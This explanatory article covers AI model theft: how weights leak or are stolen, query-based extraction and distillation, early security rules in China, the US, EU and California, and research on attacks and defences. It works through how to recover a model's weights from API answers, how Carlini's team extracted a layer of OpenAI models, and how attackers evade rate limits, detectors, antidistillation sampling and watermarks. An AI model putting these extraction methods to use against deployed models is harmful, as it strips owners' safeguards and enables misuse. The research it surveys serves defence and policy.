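# Model theft and the security practices of AI developers before the first binding rules

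## What model theft is and when the first rules arrived

Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a trained AI model without its owner's consent. A thief can copy the file that holds the model, or send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. Researchers have studied theft by imitation in earnest since 2016. By 2024, security specialists were discussing theft of the file as a problem for national security as well as for business. For most of those years, developers decided for themselves how much security to use, because the early AI rules in China and the United States did not require them to protect their models. The European Union introduced such a requirement in August 2025.

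### What there is to steal

A trained model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies how many layers of arithmetic there are and how each one feeds the next. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and they start out roughly random. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the model can translate or write code, and this ability depends on the values the weights have reached.

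One training project produces several sets of weights, each a file that somebody could copy. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, distinguishes the weights from the main training run, those saved at checkpoints along the way, and those of fine-tuned versions, which have had further training for a particular purpose.

The file of weights is small compared with the resources needed to produce it. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The largest models run to terabytes, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing weights. The report puts training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Reproducing such weights independently would take chips, training data and the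 engineers' accumulated know-how, but running a copy takes only computers and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token averages about three quarters of a word). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens.

RAND also concentrated on weights because a company has some chance of protecting them. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many staff need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from the public web or from commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights are too large to memorise, and few people need to read the whole file, even if many need to use the model. Several terabytes of weights leaving a company's network are also easier to notice than a page of design notes.

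Once model weights have been stolen, the owner cannot get them back. A company can cancel a stolen password, but stolen weights work without contacting the owner's servers, and whoever has them can duplicate them at almost no cost. If the owner later fixes a flaw or adds a safeguard, the stolen copies do not change. A court order against one holder does not stop the others. RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

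### Two routes and three places

Weight theft means copying the weight file itself, through a break-in, an insider or a leak. The thief gets an exact copy of the model but first has to gain access to the file.

Query extraction requires only the access a paying customer already has. Many companies sell the use of a model through a prediction API, an online interface that returns the model's answers and keeps the weights on the owner's servers. The attacker sends inputs, records the answers, and trains a substitute model on the pairs. Some interfaces also return a confidence value, the probability the model assigns to its answer, which gives the attacker more to learn from. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that attackers have in some cases built copies with almost identical behaviour from the predicted labels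 alone. Since each query costs money and may attract attention, attackers often choose the inputs whose answers will improve the substitute most. Statisticians call this active learning, though the labels come from the victim's model instead of the usual human expert.

Researchers mostly call this model extraction or model stealing, and Oliynyk and colleagues list seven further names for it. They also use the term for attacks with narrower aims, such as recovering the architecture or the training settings, and for attacks that exploit side channels (unintended traces that software or hardware gives off while the model runs). In the great majority of the papers they reviewed, the attacker trains a substitute model.

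Developers routinely use the same procedure to make models that are cheaper to run. They train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", with little loss of accuracy. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. A developer distilling its own model can also match the student to the teacher's inner layers, which a customer using an API never sees. Otherwise the technique is the same, and distillation becomes query extraction when the teacher's owner has not consented.

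Which of these routes matters depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the owner's servers behind a prediction API, any customer could try to extract it, while stealing the weights requires a break-in or an insider. An on-device model's weights are stored and run on the user's own phone or computer, so the developer has already given the file to everyone who installed the app and can only make it harder to read, for instance by encrypting it.

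Third, the owner may publish the weights for anyone to download. Copying them is then not theft, because the owner has agreed to it. A licence may still restrict what people do with the copy, but breaking those terms is a separate matter from theft. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because guarding one copy gains nothing when anyone can download another. The weights are still worth guarding until they are released, and RAND thinks a developer should decide whether to publish by asking whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

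### Three harms

The oldest worry is lost investment. A competitor with a copy avoids what the owner spent on data, expertise and computing time. Oliynyk and colleagues frame the whole subject as a threat to the intellectual property of companies that charge by the query. Either route can cause this loss, and even a mediocre imitation may be good enough to undercut the original on price.

A copy can also make it easier to attack systems that rely on the original model. In an evasion attack on a spam filter, for example, the sender alters a message slightly so that the filter misclassifies it but a human reader barely notices the change. Finding the right alteration by trial and error against the live filter is slow and conspicuous. An attacker with a copy can inspect its weights, calculate which alterations will change its decision, and test thousands of variants in private before sending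 one to the real filter. The more closely the copy reproduces the original's mistakes, the better this works. The attack may harm the filter's users more than its owner.

The third harm, misuse, dominates the recent policy literature. Companies that serve a powerful model through an API can train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they can watch for abuse and close accounts. These safeguards depend on control of the servers or the weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. RAND considered such abuse "eminently feasible" once someone has the weights. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of possible misuse, and cited growing concern that future models may pose national security risks.

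These harms fall on different people, which affects whether developers would protect their models adequately without being required to. A company has a strong reason to prevent the loss of its own investment, but less reason to pay to protect strangers from harm. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind them had acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. They considered the question open for AI. Some developers had made voluntary security commitments, but competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches cast doubt on whether self-regulation was enough. Overly strict requirements, however, could slow innovation and shut out small firms.

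### What the first rules required

China was first to regulate generative AI, but its rules barely address model theft. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the country's internet regulator released on 13 July 2023 according to Air University, took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. No clause deals with protecting model weights. Article 4 includes a general requirement to respect intellectual property and protect commercial secrets, Article 9 gives providers the usual information security obligations of online publishers, and Article 19 forbids inspectors to leak trade secrets they learn through their work. The most relevant provision may be Article 7, which requires providers to use foundation models from lawful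 sources. On its face, that would bar providers from building a service on a stolen model, but it does not require the model's owner to protect it. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public.

The United States began with a duty to report. Leading developers had already made voluntary commitments to the government on weight security in July 2023. Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies were to report who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how the training process was protected against sophisticated threats. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23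 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order set no minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor weight security could have complied by reporting it accurately. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It also requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay. The law presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 does not define "adequate", but *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives some idea of what legislators meant. It mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft as risks, and securing weights,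 algorithms, servers and data sets as possible remedies.

New models had to comply from August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but nobody could enforce compliance until the European Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

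Most of the practical detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way to meet Article 55. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to name the attackers they intend to withstand, which must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The chapter describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million and substantial attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Each provider judges whether it should also expect, and protect against, attacks by states.

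Among the measures it then lists for unreleased weights are:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- encryption in storage and transit, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- a check at least every six months of who and what has access
- limits on the rate of output from interfaces that can reach the weights
- background checks on staff who could obtain access

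A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. It must also explain to the EU's AI Office how its protections meet its stated goal, including how far they follow outside guidance such as the RAND report, whose five security levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. If weights are stolen or leaked in a serious breach, the signatory must file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The commitment to protect a model ends when the signatory publishes or securely deletes the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

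California's law falls somewhere between a duty to report and a duty to protect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's client alert *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It requires large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers must comply with the framework they publish, so they have an enforceable duty to protect, but they write its content themselves and may redact passages whose publication would endanger their security.

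The bill's reporting duty is narrower than the European one. Under its clause on weights, theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt, but the clause does not cover a theft at that stage. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

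Both laws that require protection are aimed at a small group of companies. The experts who led drafting of the European chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. A bank's fraud detector or the image classifier in a phone app falls far below the thresholds. The laws are also mainly about weight theft. California's wording covers the "transfer" of weights, and a competitor that trains an imitation on a model's answers does not transfer any. The European recital refers to model theft without defining it. The code includes limits on output rates to keep the weights from leaking out, though these limits might also slow an extractor down.

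In December 2026, the US federal government still relies largely on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invites them to submit new models for government review before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order states that it does not make licensing mandatory, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Binding duties to secure model weights come from state law, and California's have been in force since January.

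## Experiments on copying a model through its answers, and on preventing it

Researchers can study query extraction, which the new laws barely cover, on their own models. They started in 2016 with models so small that an exact copy cost a few cents. With large language models, they have recovered a single layer exactly and otherwise produced only rough imitations. Most of the defences they proposed failed against some later attack.

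### Exact copies of small models

By 2016, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, train a model on it and query the model online. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other people for predictions, a business that works only if the buyers cannot copy the model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then tried to reconstruct them using only the prediction APIs.

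The easiest target was logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

Here x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and β for the constant. The customer chooses x, and the API returns p as a confidence value. Rearranging the formula gives:

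w·x + β = ln(p/(1 − p))

The attacker can calculate the right-hand side from the API's answer. The only unknowns are w and β on the left, and the equation is linear in them. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, as long as no query is redundant.

Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, an applicant's income (x₁) and debt (x₂), each measured relative to the average, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The attacker sends three queries:

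| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Since β is 0.5, w₁ must be 2 and w₂ must be −1. The attacker now has the lender's whole model and never needs to pay for another prediction. Almost any three queries would have worked, unless the three points lay on a single line, because the third equation would then follow from the other two.

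On the yes-or-no data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. The size of the training set did not affect the number of queries needed. A model with 100 inputs would take 101 queries to copy, even if its owner had paid to train it on a million records.

Models that choose among more than two classes have a set of weights for each class, and their equations are no longer linear, but a computer can still solve them numerically. The attack also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 weights, though it took more queries. A copy made with 2,225 queries agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of test cases, and one made with 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96 percent.

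Decision trees needed a different approach. A tree sends each input down a series of branches to an endpoint, which has its own prediction and confidence value. Two inputs that receive the same confidence value probably reached the same endpoint, so the researchers could use these values to map the branches.

The attacks on the live services gave these results. The last column applies the prices that the paper quotes.

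| Service and model | Training data | Queries | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML, decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds | $0.12 to $5.75 |
| BigML, decision tree | Survey on steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | $0.40 to $20.07 |

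Each copy gave the same answer as the original on every input tested. The digits model had 64 inputs and ten possible answers, so it had ten sets of 65 unknowns, which explains the 650 queries. Some of the 1,485 queries for the income model were used to work out how Amazon processed the inputs before they reached the model. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. At BigML, 1,000 queries used at least 100 credits, worth between $0.10 and $5 depending on the customer's subscription. The model's owner could set the fee per prediction. Anyone who wanted more than about 1,150 predictions from the credit model would have saved money by copying it.

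A copy can also reveal information about the people in the original model's training data. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces by querying a face recognition model many thousands of times. Tramèr and colleagues copied such a model first and then ran the reconstruction on the copy. They recovered the faces of all 40 people in the training set with about one-twentieth as many queries.

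The obvious countermeasure was to stop returning confidence values. In the lender example, three queries would then return only "repay", "repay" and "default", and many different models would fit those answers. The attacker has to query many more cases, preferably borderline ones, and train a model on the labels. For several kinds of model, Tramèr and colleagues still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99 percent of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Copying the digits model took 65,000 queries instead of 650, which would cost $6.50 at Amazon's price and hardly deter a competitor. Neural networks took 108,200 queries on average, and the researchers doubted that copying them would be cheaper than paying for predictions.

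The researchers reported their results to the affected companies in February 2016. Wired covered the paper under the headline "How to Steal an AI". In *Hype or Reality?*, a post on BigML's blog, atakancetinsoy (2016) complained that Wired had wrongly reported that the company did not respond. Wired added a short paragraph summarising BigML's reply.

### From image classifiers to language models

In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues traced the earliest work on the subject to 2005. When the field began to grow quickly in 2016, most papers were about attacks, but papers on defences caught up from 2018.

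Some early attackers copied a model only to help them fool the original. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues built substitutes for classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, an online deep learning service. They used the substitutes to prepare evasion attacks, which fooled MetaMind's model 84 percent of the time, Google's 89 percent and Amazon's 96 percent. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Papernot's team aimed for copies that agreed with the target on only about 80 percent of test cases. An attacker who wants to get past a spam filter can therefore use a much worse copy than one who wants to sell a rival product.

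Researchers came to judge copies by two measures, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how well the copy does the original's job. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. A copy can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, and aiming for accuracy led to different kinds of attack than aiming for fidelity.

From 2019 onwards, one group of researchers tried to copy neural networks closely enough to recover their actual weights. They succeeded with small networks of a particularly simple design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these methods do not carry over to commercial language models. The methods require tiny adjustments to numerical inputs, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models also contain components that the methods cannot handle,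 give outputs with limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger.

Carlini and colleagues started with the network's last layer. This layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token the model could produce next, about 100,000 scores in GPT-4's case. Because so many scores depend on so few internal numbers, they follow a pattern, and a large enough collection of them reveals how many internal numbers there are and, with more work, the layer's weights. OpenAI's API did not return all the scores, but it let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the chance of chosen ones. The researchers could reconstruct the full set of scores from that.

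With OpenAI's permission, researchers extracted the last layer of two of its older models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in total. OpenAI confirmed that the internal sizes they had found were right, and the extracted weights matched the real ones almost perfectly, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack could not determine. The researchers also found the internal size of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, but withheld it at OpenAI's request. They did not extract the last layer of these models, in order to protect the weights, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

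OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had independently found the same weakness, which suggests that attackers could have found it too. The attack was the first to extract precise information from inside a deployed model of this kind, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. They left open whether exact extraction posed any greater threat than ordinary distillation.

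Imitating a model's behaviour proved easier to extend to new kinds of model. By 2020 researchers had imitated BERT-family language models and commercial translation systems, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Chatbots were harder to copy well. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which Gudibande and colleagues trained openly available language models on ChatGPT's answers. The resulting models picked up ChatGPT's style but got far more facts wrong than ChatGPT did.

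Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six such attacks under the same conditions. Each had 1,000 queries to transfer the abilities of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to one with 8 billion. The copies' average scores on six standard tests ranged from 56 to 61 percent. The attacks ranked differently on how closely the copies' wording resembled the original's. Model Leeching, which keeps only the final answers, produced a copy that scored within a fraction of a point of the best on the tests but resembled the original least in wording.

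More queries did not reliably produce a better copy. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 1,000 to 10,000 for four of the attacks, two of the copies kept their test scores but resembled the original much less. The copy made by Model Leeching did noticeably worse on the tests. The attacker's choice of questions and use of the answers in training mattered as much as the number of queries.

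### Limiting what the interface returns

Developers can make a copy harder to train by returning less information. They might round the confidence values, report only the highest ones, or leave them out.

Rounding would do little to protect the lender's model. If the API had returned 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would have calculated weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49, compared with true values of 2, −1 and 0.5. The line that separates likely payers from likely defaulters would hardly have moved. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks of this type, and BigML was already rounding to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used labels alone. Rounding worked better for decision trees that predict a category, because different endpoints began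 to share the same confidence value and the attacker could no longer tell them apart. For most of the trees tested, rounding to three or four places was enough to severely weaken the attack.

Later attacks depended even less on precise values. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an attack that generates artificial images to use as queries. Rounding lowered the accuracy of its copies by less than one percentage point on three sets of images and raised it on the fourth. Reporting only the top few probabilities lowered accuracy from 81 to 70 percent on the hardest set but made no useful difference on the two easiest.

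A defender can also distort the probabilities, but has to leave the most probable class on top because honest customers still need the right answer. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that an attacker can then discard the distorted numbers and train on the top-class labels alone. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, had already found that labels were enough to train an accurate copy, and that probabilities mainly helped attackers who wanted to use the copy to fool the original.

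Withholding information works best against attacks that depend on it, such as the attack on the last layer of OpenAI's models. Carlini and colleagues calculated that this attack would cost ten times as much if customers could not both adjust and view token probabilities in the same query. Removing the adjustment feature would have stopped their attacks altogether, but some customers had legitimate uses for it, such as forcing answers into a fixed format. Many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities.

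However, a chatbot's customers need its text, and text is enough for distillation. The most valuable text is often the reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step, because a student model can learn the method as well as the answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers a summary of some models' reasoning instead of the original. It also describes a defence found in leaked source code from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, in which the company's API inserts descriptions of non-existent tools into the model's instructions.

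Researchers have also tried to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy. In antidistillation sampling, the protected model favours words likely to harm a student model trained on them. Its inventors reported that this reduced a student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the protected model's own accuracy by 20 percent. They assumed an attacker would ask each question once and train on whatever answer came back.

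Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and the same 5,231 school-level maths problems, but with a slightly more active attacker. Simple cleaning of the collected answers recovered much of the lost accuracy at every strength of the defence they tested. At the three weakest settings, an attacker who could send twice as many queries as there were problems recovered nearly all of it. At every setting, the defence almost completely failed if the attacker could send many queries and the interface let customers write the opening of the model's reply. DeepSeek's API offers this feature. Anthropic dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

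Stronger settings make the protected model wrong more often, so honest customers have to repeat their questions. If a provider allows customers enough queries to get a correct answer, an attacker can use the same allowance to undo most of the defense's effect.

Liu and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and two similar defences. Antidistillation sampling weakened one attack but had little effect on two others, including the simplest, which trains the student model on the answers. A defence that rewrites the model's reasoning weakened the attacks more consistently, though only modestly.

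### Detecting suspicious queries

A provider could also leave its answers unchanged and look for customers who seem to be copying the model. The best-known detector is PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2018. It measures how far apart a customer's successive queries are. In ordinary use, these distances should form a bell curve. The attacks known at the time produced many of their queries by systematically modifying earlier ones, which distorted the curve. PRADA detected all of these attacks, in some cases after as few as 100 queries, and raised no false alarms.

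PRADA's success depended on the assumption, stated by Juuti and colleagues, that attackers lack a large supply of natural examples and have to make up their own. The assumption soon failed. An attack called Knockoff Nets sends ordinary photographs unrelated to the target's task, and *D-ADD* reports that PRADA cannot detect them. Even made-up queries could get past PRADA if the attacker produced them differently. *ES Attack* reports that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 artificial images from its attack and was too slow for a commercial service.

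Newer detectors for language models have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on an attack that generates questions from templates and follows them up with further questions, and two of the detectors recognised this traffic. But when the attacker drew questions from a fixed pool of public chat messages and test questions, its traffic looked much like everyone else's. Detectors examine only the queries, and a question about algebra looks the same whether the sender wants the answer or a training example.

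Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts so that none stands out. Carlini and colleagues note that a provider would have to pool all its customers' queries to stop this, at some risk to their privacy. Companies that reported distillation campaigns in 2026 watch for coordinated activity, according to Libon and colleagues. These companies have information that academic detectors do not use, such as payment details and network addresses, so they may be able to catch more than the published detectors did.

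### Watermarks and ownership tests

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that a watermark lets the owner identify a distilled model afterwards but does not stop the distillation.

Watermarks for image classifiers often rely on secret test inputs. The owner trains the model to give an odd answer to certain images, such as calling a particular pattern a cat, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answer, which an independently trained model would be unlikely to do. The thief's best response is to alter the copy until it loses the odd answers but keeps the useful ones. *SoK* (2021), a systematic review of these schemes, tested them against various removal methods and found combinations that removed every watermark surveyed.

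The owner of a language model can hide a statistical pattern in its text, such as by slightly favouring certain words. A copy trained on enough of this text should reproduce the pattern. Liu and colleagues tested three such schemes and found that the pattern often failed to transfer. One scheme frequently left no detectable trace in the copy. Another sometimes gave a higher detection score to a copy trained on unmarked text than to one trained on marked text. The schemes also did little to degrade the copies, so an owner can't rely on them to prevent copying or to prove it.

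An attacker who suspects a watermark can reword the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried this with a paraphrasing program and by translating the text into French and back. Both methods weakened the only watermark signal that had clearly carried over to a copy trained in the simplest way, but they also made the copies worse. Translation lowered the average test score from 58 to 49 percent and made the copy's wording much less like the original's. Paraphrasing lowered the score by only two points, which an attacker who cares more about abilities than style would probably accept.

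Some ownership tests need no preparation. The owner asks the suspect model a set of diagnostic questions and measures how closely its answers match the original's. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, DuFFin, which did not consistently rank copies above unrelated models in similarity to the original, so an owner who relied on it could accuse an innocent developer or miss a real copy.

Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) cite a legal analysis according to which the law protects models as trade secrets, and they conclude that an owner loses this protection once the model leaks. If they are right, a watermark could show where a copy came from, but too late for the owner to suppress it.

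### Comparing the results and scaling them up

Many of these findings conflict because the researchers tested different attackers. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers, the most studied type of target, and found that few defined a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In some of the papers that defined one, the experiments did not follow it.

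One review sorted the papers by three things the attacker might know: what kind of data the target model was trained on, how much detail its answers contained, and what architecture it used. A quarter of the 24 resulting combinations had never been studied, and the most popular one had at most 11 papers. The review considers comparisons fair only between attacks in the same combination, since an attacker who has the original training images has a much easier task than one who has none.

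The papers also measured success differently, with no single measure appearing in all 47. Only 18 specified whether the copy started from scratch or from a model that had already learned to recognise images, which can be a large advantage. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, but attacks that relied on artificial images often took millions. Oliynyk and colleagues think these attacks are probably useless against real services because those services often limit queries far more tightly.

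Libon and colleagues make the same complaint about defences for language models. They argue that a claim of success means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can send, how many different questions it has, and which features the interface offers. Their results with antidistillation sampling support this for the two assumptions they varied. A larger query budget, or an interface that let the attacker write the opening of a reply, could make an apparently strong defence weak. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues, published in October 2026, goes some way towards a common standard. It covers two pairs of models, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results may change with others.

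Of the 47 papers with image experiments, 45 tested their attacks on tiny pictures of handwritten digits, clothing or everyday objects. None tried the larger architectures that led the field when Oliynyk and colleagues were writing. The exact methods of 2016 would be impractical against a frontier model. One query per weight gave a 98.7 percent match on the small neural network. At that rate, copying a model with 70 billion weights would take 70 billion queries, even if the method worked on language models.

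Imitation is harder to rule out. Gudibande failed to reproduce ChatGPT's knowledge, which suggests that training on answers alone transfers less than it appears to. But Libon and colleagues note that small models trained on the output of frontier reasoning models have done well in mathematics and programming at a fraction of the usual training cost. An attacker may also need only part of what the original can do, as when a competitor wants a copy only for programming. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which copies of an image classifier scored higher for the same number of queries when the attacker targeted only some of its categories.

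The public experiments do not show how closely a large student model could imitate a frontier model if it were trained on answers to millions of well-chosen questions. Testing this would be expensive and, on a commercial service, would need the owner's consent. Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models in 2024 because those were the only production models they could get permission to attack in advance.

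## Measurements of models shipped inside mobile apps

Researchers can study on-device models without a company's permission, because anyone who downloads the app has the file. They can also check thousands of apps at once. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020; revised for publication in 2021), the best-known count, found that 41 percent of the Android apps containing a model stored it without encryption. The researchers were able to test only 29 of the encrypted apps, and recovered models from most of them.

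### Finding the models and testing for encryption

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their program unpacked each app and searched its code for the names of machine learning frameworks, the software that runs a model. It then looked for model files by name and folder, ignoring files that were smaller than 8 kilobytes or had an unlikely extension such as .jpg.

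The study found on-device models in 1,468 apps. Of these, 872 used liveness detection, which checks that the camera is looking at a real person rather than a photograph. More than 100 of the apps offered banking or loans. A fraudster with a copy of the model could practise fooling the check in private.

To recognise encryption, the program measured each file's entropy, which is highest when the bytes look completely random. A byte has 256 possible values. If pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have value i, the entropy in bits per byte is:

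H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A file's entropy score would be 1 if it used only two byte values equally often, and 8, the maximum, if it used all 256 equally often. Encrypted data looks random, so encrypted files score close to 8, while most unencrypted models from 360 Mobile Assistant scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, the average for a sample of encrypted models. Compression also raises entropy, so they excluded compressed files, which they could recognise by their type and opening bytes.

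They did not count obfuscation as protection. Obfuscating a model, for example by removing the names of its layers, makes it harder to understand, but a thief can still run it.

The researchers checked the program on 219 apps that used machine learning and 219 that did not. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the machine learning apps, or 14 percent. The paper gives 6.8 percent, which is 30 out of all 438 apps. In a sample of 100 apps flagged in the main collection, three had been flagged by mistake. Of the files the program identified as models, 91 percent in a Chinese sample and 97 percent in a Google Play sample were models.

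The researchers tested the entropy measure on only 40 files, ten of them encrypted. They also checked the program's results by running 23 Google Play apps it had classed as encrypted. Two did not use encryption, and one did not use machine learning at all.

Sun and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the severity of the problem, because they used simple tools and a more skilled attacker could do better. This argument is good for the recovery of encrypted models but less convincing for the 41 percent figure. Some apps classed as encrypted were not, which makes the figure too low, but the entropy test can also miss encryption in very small files, which would make it too high. Even 8 kilobytes of perfectly random data scores only about 7.98, because the 256 byte values don't come up equally often in such a short file. This probably affected few models, since the smallest one the researchers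 list among those they recovered was 60 kilobytes.

### Differences between stores and suppliers

The share of apps with models that left them unencrypted varied widely by store. It was 74 percent on Google Play, 41 percent on Tencent My App and 34 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant. Because 360 Mobile Assistant supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, the overall figure mostly reflects that one Chinese store.

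Whether an app's model was encrypted seems to depend largely on where the developer got it. Many developers bought models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition software. More than 79 percent of apps using SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, against about 20 percent of those using Google's TensorFlow or Tencent's NCNN. Only 22 percent of the encrypted files were unique to one app, and one liveness detector appeared in 81 apps. Many developers whose apps had encrypted models probably bought them already encrypted.

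Some developers who left their models unprotected knew the risk. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking models in mobile apps, blames unprotected models on developers' "scant knowledge" of theft and protection. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors and heard back from five, four of which left their models unencrypted. Two of those four had not known about the leak or its possible impact, while the other two understood the problem but had no good solution.

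### Recovering encrypted models

Encryption protects a model in storage, but the phone has to decrypt the model before running it. An attacker who owns the phone can therefore wait for the app to decrypt the model and look for the copy in memory. Sun and colleagues did this with ordinary analysis tools on their own phones.

The researchers tried to extract models from 82 apps. They took 23 from Google Play, a random half of those with apparently encrypted models, and chose 59 Chinese apps for the popularity of their models and for variety. They did not get an encrypted model to run in 53 of the apps, often because the app required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the remaining 29.

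The percentages from the two stages have different denominators:

| What the researchers counted | Number | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apps with on-device models | 1,468 | 46,753 apps collected | 3% |
| Apps with unencrypted models | 602 | 1,468 apps with models | 41% |
| Unencrypted model files | 4,254 | 6,522 model files | 65% |
| Successful recoveries | 18 | 29 apps whose models ran | 62% |
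| Apps affected by those recoveries | 347 | 866 apps with encrypted models | 40% |

The shares here are calculated from the paper's counts. The percentages printed in the paper are 77 percent for the model files, 66 percent for the recoveries and 43 percent for the affected apps.

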